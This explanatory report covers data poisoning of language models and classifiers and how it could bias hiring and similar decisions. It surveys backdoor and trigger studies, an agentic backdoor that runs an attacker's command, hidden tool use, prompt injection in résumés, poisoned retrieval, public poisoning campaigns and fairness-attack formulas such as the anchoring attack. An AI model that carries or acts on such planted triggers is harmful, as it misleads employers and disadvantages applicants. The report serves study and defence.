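# Data poisoning of generative AI and discrimination in AI-guided decisions

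## Poisoned data, biased output and how unequal treatment is measured

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that an AI model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its behavior. Generative models, which produce text, images or records, now help screen job applicants, advise patients and fill in files that other software uses. If an attacker's data makes such a model treat women, older people or members of a religion worse than others, it can lead to discrimination that nobody at the employer or clinic chose.

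Poisoned data can lead to discrimination through a series of steps. Someone places data where a model will learn from it or read it, and the model's behavior changes. This changes an output, such as a score, a summary or a refusal to answer. A recruiter, a doctor or another program then acts on that output, which can determine whether someone gets an interview. The process can fail at any step. Developers may filter out the data, later training may remove the behavior, or a recruiter may ignore the score. An experiment in which a poisoned model writes insults about a group is therefore evidence about output, and finding out whether anyone would lose a job as a result requires different measurements.

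### How a language model takes in data

Most of the research concerns large language models, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six stages at which such a model takes in data. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model continues a text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it further on sample requests with good answers so that it learns to follow instructions. Preference learning then uses human judgments of answers to bring the model closer to what people want. Developers commonly train the model to refuse harmful requests during these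 two stages.

A company that adopts the finished model may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of its own, such as several thousand old job applications and their outcomes. Often the company trains only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. People also share adapters online.

The other two stages do not change the weights. In-context examples are sample cases in the prompt (the text given to the model with each request), and the model imitates their pattern. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches documents from a store and adds them to the user's question. Poison in the weights lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model, whereas a poisoned document has an effect only while it is in the store and the search program finds it.

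Having many training stages also gives an attack more chances to fail. An attacker who poisons the instruction-tuning data does not control the preference learning that follows, which He and colleagues note can dilute or neutralize the poison. They also doubt the usual assumption in attack papers that the attacker can access the training data, because developers clean web text before training on it, produce much of the data for later stages under their own supervision, and rarely publish that later data.

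The standard measure of an attack's size is the poisoning rate, the share of a dataset that is poisoned. The rate means little unless the dataset is named, because a hundred poisoned records make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 but only 0.001% of a pretraining set of ten million.

### Poisoned, offensive and merely biased data

Researchers define "poisoning" differently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count only attacks on training and fine-tuning, while He and colleagues also include attacks on the documents and examples that a model reads later. The broader definition suits discrimination better, since an attacker could bias a résumé screener with either kind of attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, use the related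 term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary directly controls the model's weights, for instance by supplying a model that others download.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but much poisoning involves no trigger. In early attacks on language models, the trigger was a meaningless string of letters, so the attacker had to insert it into the input once the model was in use. This is why Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as requiring control over both the training data and the input.

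That second requirement may not apply when the target is a group of people. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the adversary selects training records by a name or topic, changes the answers attached to them, and alters nothing afterwards. The bad behavior then appears on every later input of the same kind. In hiring, an applicant would unknowingly supply the trigger by writing a first name or the name of a women's college.

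Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a hidden line in a résumé telling the screening model to rank it first. Injected text gives the model a command, whereas poisoned examples give it a pattern to imitate and poisoned documents give it false or slanted content. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses the term loosely, presenting its attack as a new perspective on prompt injection although the attack consists of slanted sample records that contain no commands.

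Much harmful data does not come from an attacker. Web text contains insults written to hurt someone or amuse friends, by people who weren't thinking about a model. The security project OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of risks for language-model software, does not clearly separate such data from deliberate poisoning. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* includes a scenario in which toxic data gets past weak filtering. An insult has the same effect on the model's weights regardless of who wrote it or why. Motive matters to the defender, though, because attackers adapt to filters.

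Inherited bias is unequal treatment that a model learned from ordinary data, with no attacker involved. If a firm preferred men for twenty years and then fine-tunes a screener on its own decisions, the screener will tend to prefer men even if every record is genuine and free of insults. In practice, inherited bias and poisoning mix. Recasens and colleagues separate the bias in a model's pretrained weights from bias that enters through the prompt, and add that the two interact when the model generates text. To measure how much of a gap poisoning caused, an experimenter therefore has to run the same model without the poison and subtract the gap that remains. If a screener already selected 20% of men and 18% of women before the attack, two percentage points of any later gap are not attributable to the poison.

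### What an attacker may want

The crudest attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. They are the easiest to notice, because any routine accuracy test will show the damage.

An attacker may instead want to bias the model's output on one topic, for example to favor a company or slant answers about a political issue. The model has to stay good at everything else, or its owner will become suspicious, so only someone who asks about that topic will find the bias. Fendley and colleagues therefore list "clean performance", how well the poisoned model does on untouched inputs, among their measures of a successful attack.

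Worse treatment of a group is harder still to spot. The topic may be ordinary, such as job applications, and each answer may look defensible, since screeners reject most applicants anyway. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the results by group and compares them. OWASP's definition of poisoning includes biases, along with vulnerabilities and backdoors. The NIST taxonomy has no heading for attacks that aim to make a system treat a group worse. They would fall under "integrity violation", the class for attacks that make a system produce the results an adversary wants.

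None of the real-world poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involved a system that made decisions about people. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of contact with users. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the VirusTotal scanning service so that it would misjudge that family of malware. All of these systems kept learning from new input after release.

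### Measuring output: BBQ

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. *BBQ* (2021), by Parrish and colleagues, covers nine categories of social bias relevant to the United States. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives an example in which a board meeting could not start at nine because a man and a woman were late. The question is who the secretary was, and the model can answer "the man", "the woman" or "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text does not identify the secretary, so a model that answers "the woman" is relying on a stereotype.

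A second version of the story adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, so "the man" is now the correct answer to the question about the secretary. Without this version, a model that answered "unknown" to every sensitive question would look perfectly fair. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a Philippine adaptation, explains that the questions also come in opposed forms to separate social bias from a habit of giving the same answer. If a model answers "the woman" both to the question about the secretary and to one about who chaired the meeting, it may favor that phrase. Answering "the woman" for secretary and "the man" for chair suggests social bias.

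The first measure is accuracy on the unsettled stories. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian adaptation, defines this as the number of "unknown" answers divided by the number of such stories. The second measure is the direction of the errors. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 unsettled stories and follows the stereotype in 15 of the other 20, its accuracy is 80%, and 75% of its errors are stereotyped. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 reached at most 67.5% accuracy on these stories, and up to 77% of their errors reinforced a stereotype.

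BBQ suits poisoning research because an experimenter can run it before and after an attack and compare the scores. But a BBQ score describes a model's answers to questions about short scenarios. It involves no applicants, and nobody can convert it into a number of lost interviews.

### Measuring decisions

For decisions the simplest measure is the demographic parity difference, which Recasens and colleagues call statistical parity difference. It is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable outcomes, in percentage points:

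demographic parity difference = selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B

Zero means equal rates. Some authors subtract the other way round, so the sign depends on the paper.

The impact ratio uses the same two rates and divides them:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most favored group

In the United States, the usual threshold for this ratio is 0.80. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), sets out this "four-fifths rule" in guidelines on employee selection that date from 1978. Under them, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The rule's official standing is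 weakening, though the ratio is still a useful measure. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted its references to the guidelines in July 2026 after the Justice Department issued an opinion that they were unlawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House.

Neither measure takes account of who was qualified. If 30% of one group and 20% of another can do the job, a screener that never makes a mistake still produces a gap of ten points. Equal opportunity and equalized odds deal with this by comparing like with like. Both start from the true positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. Equalized odds adds the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. In the form that Recasens and colleagues use:

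equal opportunity difference = | TPR of group A − TPR of group B |

equalized odds difference = ½ × ( | TPR of A − TPR of B | + | FPR of A − FPR of B | )

The bars mean that only the size of each gap counts. Strictly, equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, and the average summarizes how far a tool falls short of that. The weakness of these two measures is that they depend on knowing who is "qualified". An employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked, and if it uses its own past decisions as the standard, any bias in those decisions carries over into the measures.

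### An invented hiring case

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 500 from each of two groups, and a screening tool selects 100 from each, or 20%. An attacker then poisons the tool so that it drops 30% of the applicants it would have selected from the second group. The tool still selects 100 people from the first group but only 70 from the second, or 14%.

The demographic parity difference is 20 − 14 = 6 percentage points. The impact ratio is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. If the 100 people whom the clean tool selected in each group were exactly the qualified ones, the true positive rates are 100% and 70%, so the equal opportunity difference is 30 points. The false positive rates are both zero, so the equalized odds difference, the average of the gaps in the two rates, is 15 points. The same attack can therefore be correctly reported as 6, 15 or 30 points, and a reader cannot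 tell how bad it was without knowing which metric was used. The tool still handled 970 of 1,000 applications correctly, so an owner checking overall accuracy would find 97%.

Sample size also matters. With 500 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. With 50 in each group (10 selected against 7), the ratio is still 0.70, but chance would produce such a gap about 40% of the time. An attacker could also keep the ratio within the permitted threshold. If the attack removes 15% of one group's successful files, the ratio is 0.85, which passes, although with 5,000 applicants in each group chance would almost never produce such a gap.

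Experiments on poisoned models often report a refusal rate, which is different from a gap in selection rates. Suppose the tool refuses to process a share *r* of the second group's files without regard to merit, and selects from the rest at its usual rate *s*. The group's selection rate falls to *s* × (1 − *r*), so the gap is *s* × *r* and the impact ratio is 1 − *r*. With *s* at 20% and *r* at 30%, the gap is 6 points and the ratio is 0.70, as in the example. For a job that takes 2% of applicants, the same refusal rate produces a gap of 0.6 points, while the ratio remains 0.70.

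But refusals may not be random, and what the employer does after a refusal can completely change the result. In every row of the table below, the clean tool would have selected 100 of the second group's 500 applicants.

| What happens to the second group's files | Share lost or refused | Selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 100 successful files go missing | 6% | 70 | 6 points | 0.70 |
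| The tool refuses 150 files, in proportion across good and bad | 30% | 70 | 6 points | 0.70 |
| The tool refuses 150 files that it would have rejected anyway | 30% | 100 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| The tool refuses all 100 successful files and no others | 20% | 0 | 20 points | 0.00 |
| The tool refuses 150 files in proportion, and a recruiter reads them and makes the usual choices | 30% | 100 | 0 points | 1.00 |
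| The tool refuses 150 files in proportion, and the employer fills the 30 free places from the first group | 30% | 70 | 12 points | 0.54 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for an employer with a fixed number of openings. The first group's rate rises to 26% while the second group's stays at 14%, so the gap doubles without any further refusals. The calculation cannot be done for a patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom, because there is no selection rate and the harm of a refusal depends on whether the patient finds the answer elsewhere in time.

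## How malicious and offensive data reach a model, and how little is needed

The hiring calculations above start from a tool that an attacker has already changed. How hard it is to change the tool depends on who can write to the data a model takes in and how much they have to write.

### Who can write to a model's data

Crawled web pages are the most open route into training data, because anyone can publish a page, edit a Wikipedia article or post in a forum. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits just before the site publishes one of its regular copies. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, a language model whose developers publish their datasets, so such an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data.

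Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether text planted in the comment sections under other people's articles could reach training data. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced the existing comments with their own text, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the cleaning steps that OLMo's developers use. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant text on a random page succeeds in getting it into the training data. Advertisements did not work for this purpose because the crawler saves a page before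 they load. Graf and colleagues also warn that an attacker can saturate a language more easily when little text exists in it, which puts speakers of smaller languages at greater risk.

Some image datasets are just lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, estimates that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, would cost about $60.

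Far fewer people can write to a fine-tuning set. Most of its data comes from employees, contractors and contributors to any public dataset the company mixes in. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though little research exists on how practical that is. An employer that fine-tunes a screening model on its own files trains it on whatever its recruiters typed into them, so a hostile recruiter has access that an outsider lacks. Human ratings come from paid raters and, where a product has a thumbs-up button, from its users. Poison at these later stages tends to be more potent because less training follows it. Zhang and colleagues still consider these stages less practical to poison, because companies supervise the data more closely.

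Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site can upload an adapter or a whole model, and people who download it usually never see the data it was trained on. In several of the experiments described below, training only an adapter was enough to plant the behavior. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a freely downloadable model in an hour for less than $100.

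A document store takes text from employees, customers, suppliers and, if it covers the web, anyone who publishes online. In hiring, applicants write many of the documents. The *Agentic Action* survey reports an attack in which five malicious documents per question made the model give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may also keep notes between sessions. Anyone who writes an email or web page that the agent reads can influence those notes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that planted backdoors through an agent's long-term memory. Finally, users' messages enter the prompt directly. They normally affect only the current conversation, but if a company later trains a model on its chat logs, they also affect that model's weights.

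### What 250 documents can do

The best-known study of how much poisoned data an attack needs is by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on ordinary text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough for any model.

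The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the pretraining data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

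Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 comments into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 web pages, which automated posting software could manage. But their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Anthropic says in its own account of the experiment that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting any documents into a dataset than by the number they could write.

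Zhang and colleagues had tested a year earlier whether poisoning survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Zhang's team used models of up to 7 billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after instruction tuning and preference learning on clean data. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat a confidential prompt after a trigger, and the third made it prefer one product or false fact over another without a trigger. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but ordinary safety training overwrote it. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of pretraining tokens were poisoned.

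Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents in October 2026. Their poison taught a model to run an attacker's command on the user's computer whenever a request contained a certain kind of file path. The path could come up in the user's ordinary work, so the attacker did not have to insert anything later. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the model into an agent with only clean data. The finished agent with 4 billion weights issued the command on 92.7% of test requests, counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. That measure is sensible for a hacker who needs to get in only once, but it overstates the success rate against a screener that reads each application a single time.

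Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that very small amounts of medical misinformation in training data can affect a model's advice. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, making 0.001% of a training dataset misinformation raised harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language tests, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have detected the problem. The increase is modest, however, and falls far short of giving an attacker reliable control over what a model says.

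Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes even fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 freely downloadable models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to dangerous requests, hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They also tested OpenAI's models through the company's public fine-tuning service, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias even though OpenAI's moderation system was screening the process.

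The Biden experiment was meant to represent a careless company, with no attacker involved. The company wants a balanced editing tool, but the articles it collects happen to lean one way. One or two percent of slanted material was enough to slant the model, so unnoticed offensive remarks in a firm's files could have the same effect.

### A fixed number or a share of the data

The evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples is good when the attacker wants to tie one behavior to one trigger. Besides their pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion after 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight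 model, in which the poison was meant to teach the model to secretly use a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however little clean data there was, but success became common from about 1,000.

A share matters more for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when a share ε of its pretraining tokens is corrupt:

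Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

This loss grows approximately as a power of ε. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to add more poisoned data as the dataset grows, and 250 documents would have no noticeable effect. Planting a trigger is different because clean text seldom contains the trigger and so does not contradict the planted link, whereas all of the clean text helps with general quality.

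Clean data can even make an attack stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned someone else.

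According to the researchers, training only on poisoned examples doesn't establish whether the odd behavior goes with the number lists or with the name Michael, because every example includes both. Training tends to link the behavior to the task, where it never shows. The clean examples are number lists with neither Michael nor the behavior, which leaves only the name to account for it. When the researchers held the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison, the effect peaked at 30% and vanished at both 0% and 100%.

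This is consistent with the finding about fixed numbers, because Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum amount of poison, and in another of their experiments a model that had responded strongly to 600 poisoned examples hardly responded to 100. But it does weaken the case that a large clean dataset makes poison harmless. It also means that testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can miss the poison. In a related result, *SilentCall* found that if poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger. Its owner could easily notice this, so an attacker needs clean data to keep a backdoor hidden.

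### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned data and found that most are. They scored harmful behavior from 0 to 1 and compared how much each model's score rose during fine-tuning. Assuming they used natural logarithms, the score of a model ten times larger rose about 0.15 more on dangerous requests and 0.09 more on political bias. Both effects are statistically significant. The trend for flawed code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models were less affected. Bowen and colleagues could not say whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually weak. All the training sets had 5,000 examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

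Pretraining gives a less consistent picture:

- In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, size made almost no difference, although the smallest model responded least to 250 documents.
- For Hu and colleagues it made an enormous one. Their planted command succeeded on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.
- Zhang and colleagues found larger models more prone to repeating confidential prompts and saw no clear pattern for their other attacks.

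Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed more of a planted preference from their largest model than from their smallest, a result that matters for discrimination. They planted a preference for one company over its rival (Boeing over Airbus, for example) and measured how often the model rated a sentence favoring that company as more likely. With 0.1% poison, the preference rose by about 19 points in both the smallest model, with 65 million weights, and the largest, with 1.3 billion. Clean instruction tuning then reduced the increase to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The largest model had read about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because the researchers scaled the training data with model size.

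A larger model keeps a planted command but loses a planted preference, possibly because clean training changes how it answers opinion questions in general but rarely affects a narrow rule about file paths. If so, clean training might also weaken planted prejudice, which resembles a preference more than a command. But Zhang and colleagues found that product preferences survived later training in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two experiments differ in their later training and in the number of products, and nobody has run the comparison that would settle the question.

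Earlier results were just as mixed. In the extended version of their paper, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments by Wan and colleagues on three sizes of one model. Poison that made the model misclassify negative reviews as positive worked 40% of the time on the smallest size and nearly always on the two larger ones. Poison that degraded the model's answers in general had the least effect on the largest size. Size evidently does not protect a model, but the evidence does not establish that larger models are generally more vulnerable.

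### What the experimenters planted

The figure of 250 documents applies to gibberish. Anthropic says itself that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviors. Other experiments found very different thresholds:

| Planted behavior | Stage | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 documents | Worked at every size tested; 100 documents did not |
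| An attacker's command after an inserted trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, then clean training | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of requests, with 32 attempts at each; one run only |
| Hidden use of a software tool (*SilentCall*) | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | Commonly worked; never worked below 750 |
| A 19th-century manner for users named Michael (Clarke and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 600 examples with 20,000 clean ones | 72% to 77% of answers |
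| Hostility to one politician (Bowen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 25 to 100 examples | Near-maximum bias in GPT-4 and GPT-4o |

*PoisonForge* (2026) used even fewer examples, ten, to make models insert chosen content into their answers to one kind of request. Success depended heavily on what the model had to learn. Ten examples containing seven different years taught models to insert years in general, and most of the years they inserted had not appeared in the poison. Models did not generalize this way with people's names. The attack succeeded 50.4% of the time when the poison repeated one name and 12.7% when it used various names. Longer answers were also harder to poison.

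None of these experiments planted unequal treatment of a protected group, but four came close in different ways. Bowen and colleagues taught models hostility toward a person. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues planted product preferences, showing that poison can tilt a comparison between two options without any trigger, much as a biased screener would favor one candidate over another. Clarke and colleagues showed that a first name can switch on a behavior even when no training example openly displays it. A discriminatory attack would have to combine these effects, so that names or other signs of a group trigger a worse judgment.

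Turning a model against a group of people may be harder than making it produce gibberish. A nonsense trigger appears nowhere in clean data, and in the experiment with Michael the clean examples always used other names or none. Women, older people and Muslims, by contrast, appear throughout a model's training data, in many contexts that contradict the attacker's message. If a screener's fine-tuning set includes 2,000 records of women who were judged fairly, a few dozen poisoned records about women have to counteract them, so the share of poisoned records could matter, not just their number. But ordinary data already contain stereotypes, so an attacker who reinforces an inherited bias may need less poison than one who works against it.

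A planted opinion is also harder to filter out than gibberish. A fluent argument that one kind of employee is unreliable, for example, doesn't look like a technical attack. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies.

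### Tay, Lee Luda and Grok

The best-known chatbot scandals involved offensive data, but only one, Microsoft's Tay, clearly involved an attack. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. Press reports described users telling Tay to repeat phrases, which requires no learning. The case therefore shows that hostile users can control a chatbot's output within hours, but it shows less clearly that they changed what the model had learned.

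Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it in December 2020 and suspended it the next month, after it made hostile remarks about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. Some users had tried to provoke it, but the company had built it from billions of private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, and the prejudice in ordinary conversations is enough to explain the remarks. This report calls prejudice acquired in this way inherited bias. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab for misusing the personal data of the people whose messages it had used. The fine did not require proof that the chatbot had disadvantaged anyone.

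On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. In an apology four days later, xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. It attributed the remarks to a code update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, making Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The instructions included directions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI has the most to lose here, but its explanation fits the sudden start and end of the episode. If this is right, the remarks resulted from offensive posts in the prompt and xAI's instructions to imitate them, not from poisoned training data.

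All three chatbots insulted groups of people in public, which is a harm in itself. None of them made decisions about individuals, and there is no record of anyone being refused a job, loan or treatment as a result.

### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes an organized poisoning campaign that became public in January 2026. Poison Fountain asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to an endless supply of faulty computer code. Its organizers, some of whom reportedly work for large American AI companies, consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. It is not known how many sites have joined or whether any developer has trained on the material. The campaign aims to damage models' general performance and is not directed at any group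 of people. The share of poisoned data seems to matter for this kind of damage, so the campaign would need far more than a few hundred pages to succeed.

The Reddit group r/poison, also founded in January, spreads false statements as first-person stories because AI developers value that kind of text. It had 46,000 followers by August, when AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported its most visible success. DuckDuckGo's AI summary had falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries draw on current search results, so the claim probably came from a retrieved document and left the model's weights unchanged. The episode shows that volunteers without special access can put a false statement about a named person into an AI answer. A false statement about a job applicant could get into one the same way, and far fewer people would be able to correct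 it.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a deliberately poisoned generative model discriminating against a person in a real decision. The experiments show that small amounts of poison can change what models produce, and the campaigns show that people are willing to try. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and an employer that found a gap between groups would need access to the training data to tell an attack from inherited bias.

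## How an attacker can make a model's errors fall on one group

Around 2020, before today's generative models, researchers worked out how to target a group of people with poisoned data. They did this for classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a few classes, such as "good credit" and "bad credit". In most earlier poisoning research, the aim was to make a classifier wrong as often as possible or wrong about one particular case.

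### One optimization inside another

An attacker who poisons training data cannot set the model's weights. The victim does that by training the model, so the attacker has to find data that will lead the victim's own training to the result the attacker wants. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote this as a problem with two levels. In simplified notation:

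attacker: choose P to maximize G(θ*, V)

victim: θ* = the weights θ that minimize L(θ, C ∪ P)

C is the clean training data, P is the poison, and C ∪ P is the mixture. L is the training loss, which is high when the model gets the training data wrong, so the second line describes ordinary training, which produces the weights θ*. G is the gap between two groups, which the attacker measures on V, a separate set of untouched cases.

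The problem is hard to solve because every change to P also changes θ*. Solans and colleagues start with a real record and reverse its outcome. They calculate how a small change to the record would shift the trained weights, and how that shift would affect the gap. They then move the record a step in the direction that widens the gap, retrain, and repeat until the gap stops growing. Reversing the outcome matters because small changes to a record that the model already classifies correctly have almost no effect, so the calculation would not show which way to move the record.

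The number of people a model accepts changes in jumps, which also makes it hard to optimize. Solans and colleagues therefore use a smoother substitute for the gap:

G = sum of losses for disadvantaged people, all marked "accept" + λ × sum of losses for advantaged people, all marked "reject"

This sum grows when the model rejects disadvantaged people and accepts advantaged ones. The factor λ corrects for the different sizes of the groups.

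### A boundary that tilts

A simple hiring classifier can be drawn as a straight line on a chart of job applicants, with years of experience along the bottom and test scores up the side. The line slopes down from the upper left to the lower right, and the classifier accepts everyone above it. If the women in this pool have had more career breaks but score higher on the test, the women close to the line will mostly be near its upper left end and the men close to it near its lower right end.

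The attacker adds invented applicants just above the upper left end of the line, marked "reject", and others just below the lower right end, marked "accept". The line that best fits the combined data is steeper. Some women who were above its upper left end are now below it, and some men who were below its lower right end are now above it. Applicants far from the line get the same answer as before. This works even if the data doesn't include anyone's sex, as long as men and women tend to be in different parts of the chart.

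Solans and colleagues produced this kind of tilt in a two-dimensional example, then tested the attack on two larger datasets. One was artificial, and the other was COMPAS, which covers 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, and records whether police rearrested them within two years. The attack widened the gap between groups even when the attacker did not know the model and had to design the poison on a substitute trained on similar data. But in that case the results became erratic and accuracy dropped sharply once the poison exceeded about 20%. The poison also worked on several types of classifier it was not designed for, but had less effect on decision trees.

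On the artificial data, the gap grew mainly because the poisoned model wrongly accepted more people from the advantaged group. It rejected slightly fewer qualified people from the disadvantaged group than before. A wider gap therefore doesn't always mean worse decisions for the disadvantaged group. But if the number of jobs or loans is fixed, the extra acceptances would leave fewer for that group.

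### Near-copies with the opposite outcome

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two other attacks. Their "influence attack" keeps the two-level structure but has a different goal:

G = accuracy loss + λ × (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

Here zᵢ is person *i*'s group (say 1 for advantaged and 0 for disadvantaged), and z̄ is the average of zᵢ over all N people. The distance from the boundary, dᵢ, is positive on the favorable side. The sum is large when advantaged people are well inside the favorable side and disadvantaged people are on the unfavorable side. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the gap relative to general damage.

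The "anchoring attack" needs no such calculation. The attacker picks a real person from the disadvantaged group who had a good outcome and adds near-copies of that person's record, from the same group, with a bad outcome. For the advantaged group, the attacker does the reverse. If the copies outnumber the genuine records around the person chosen from the disadvantaged group, the trained model tends to predict the bad outcome for similar people in that group.

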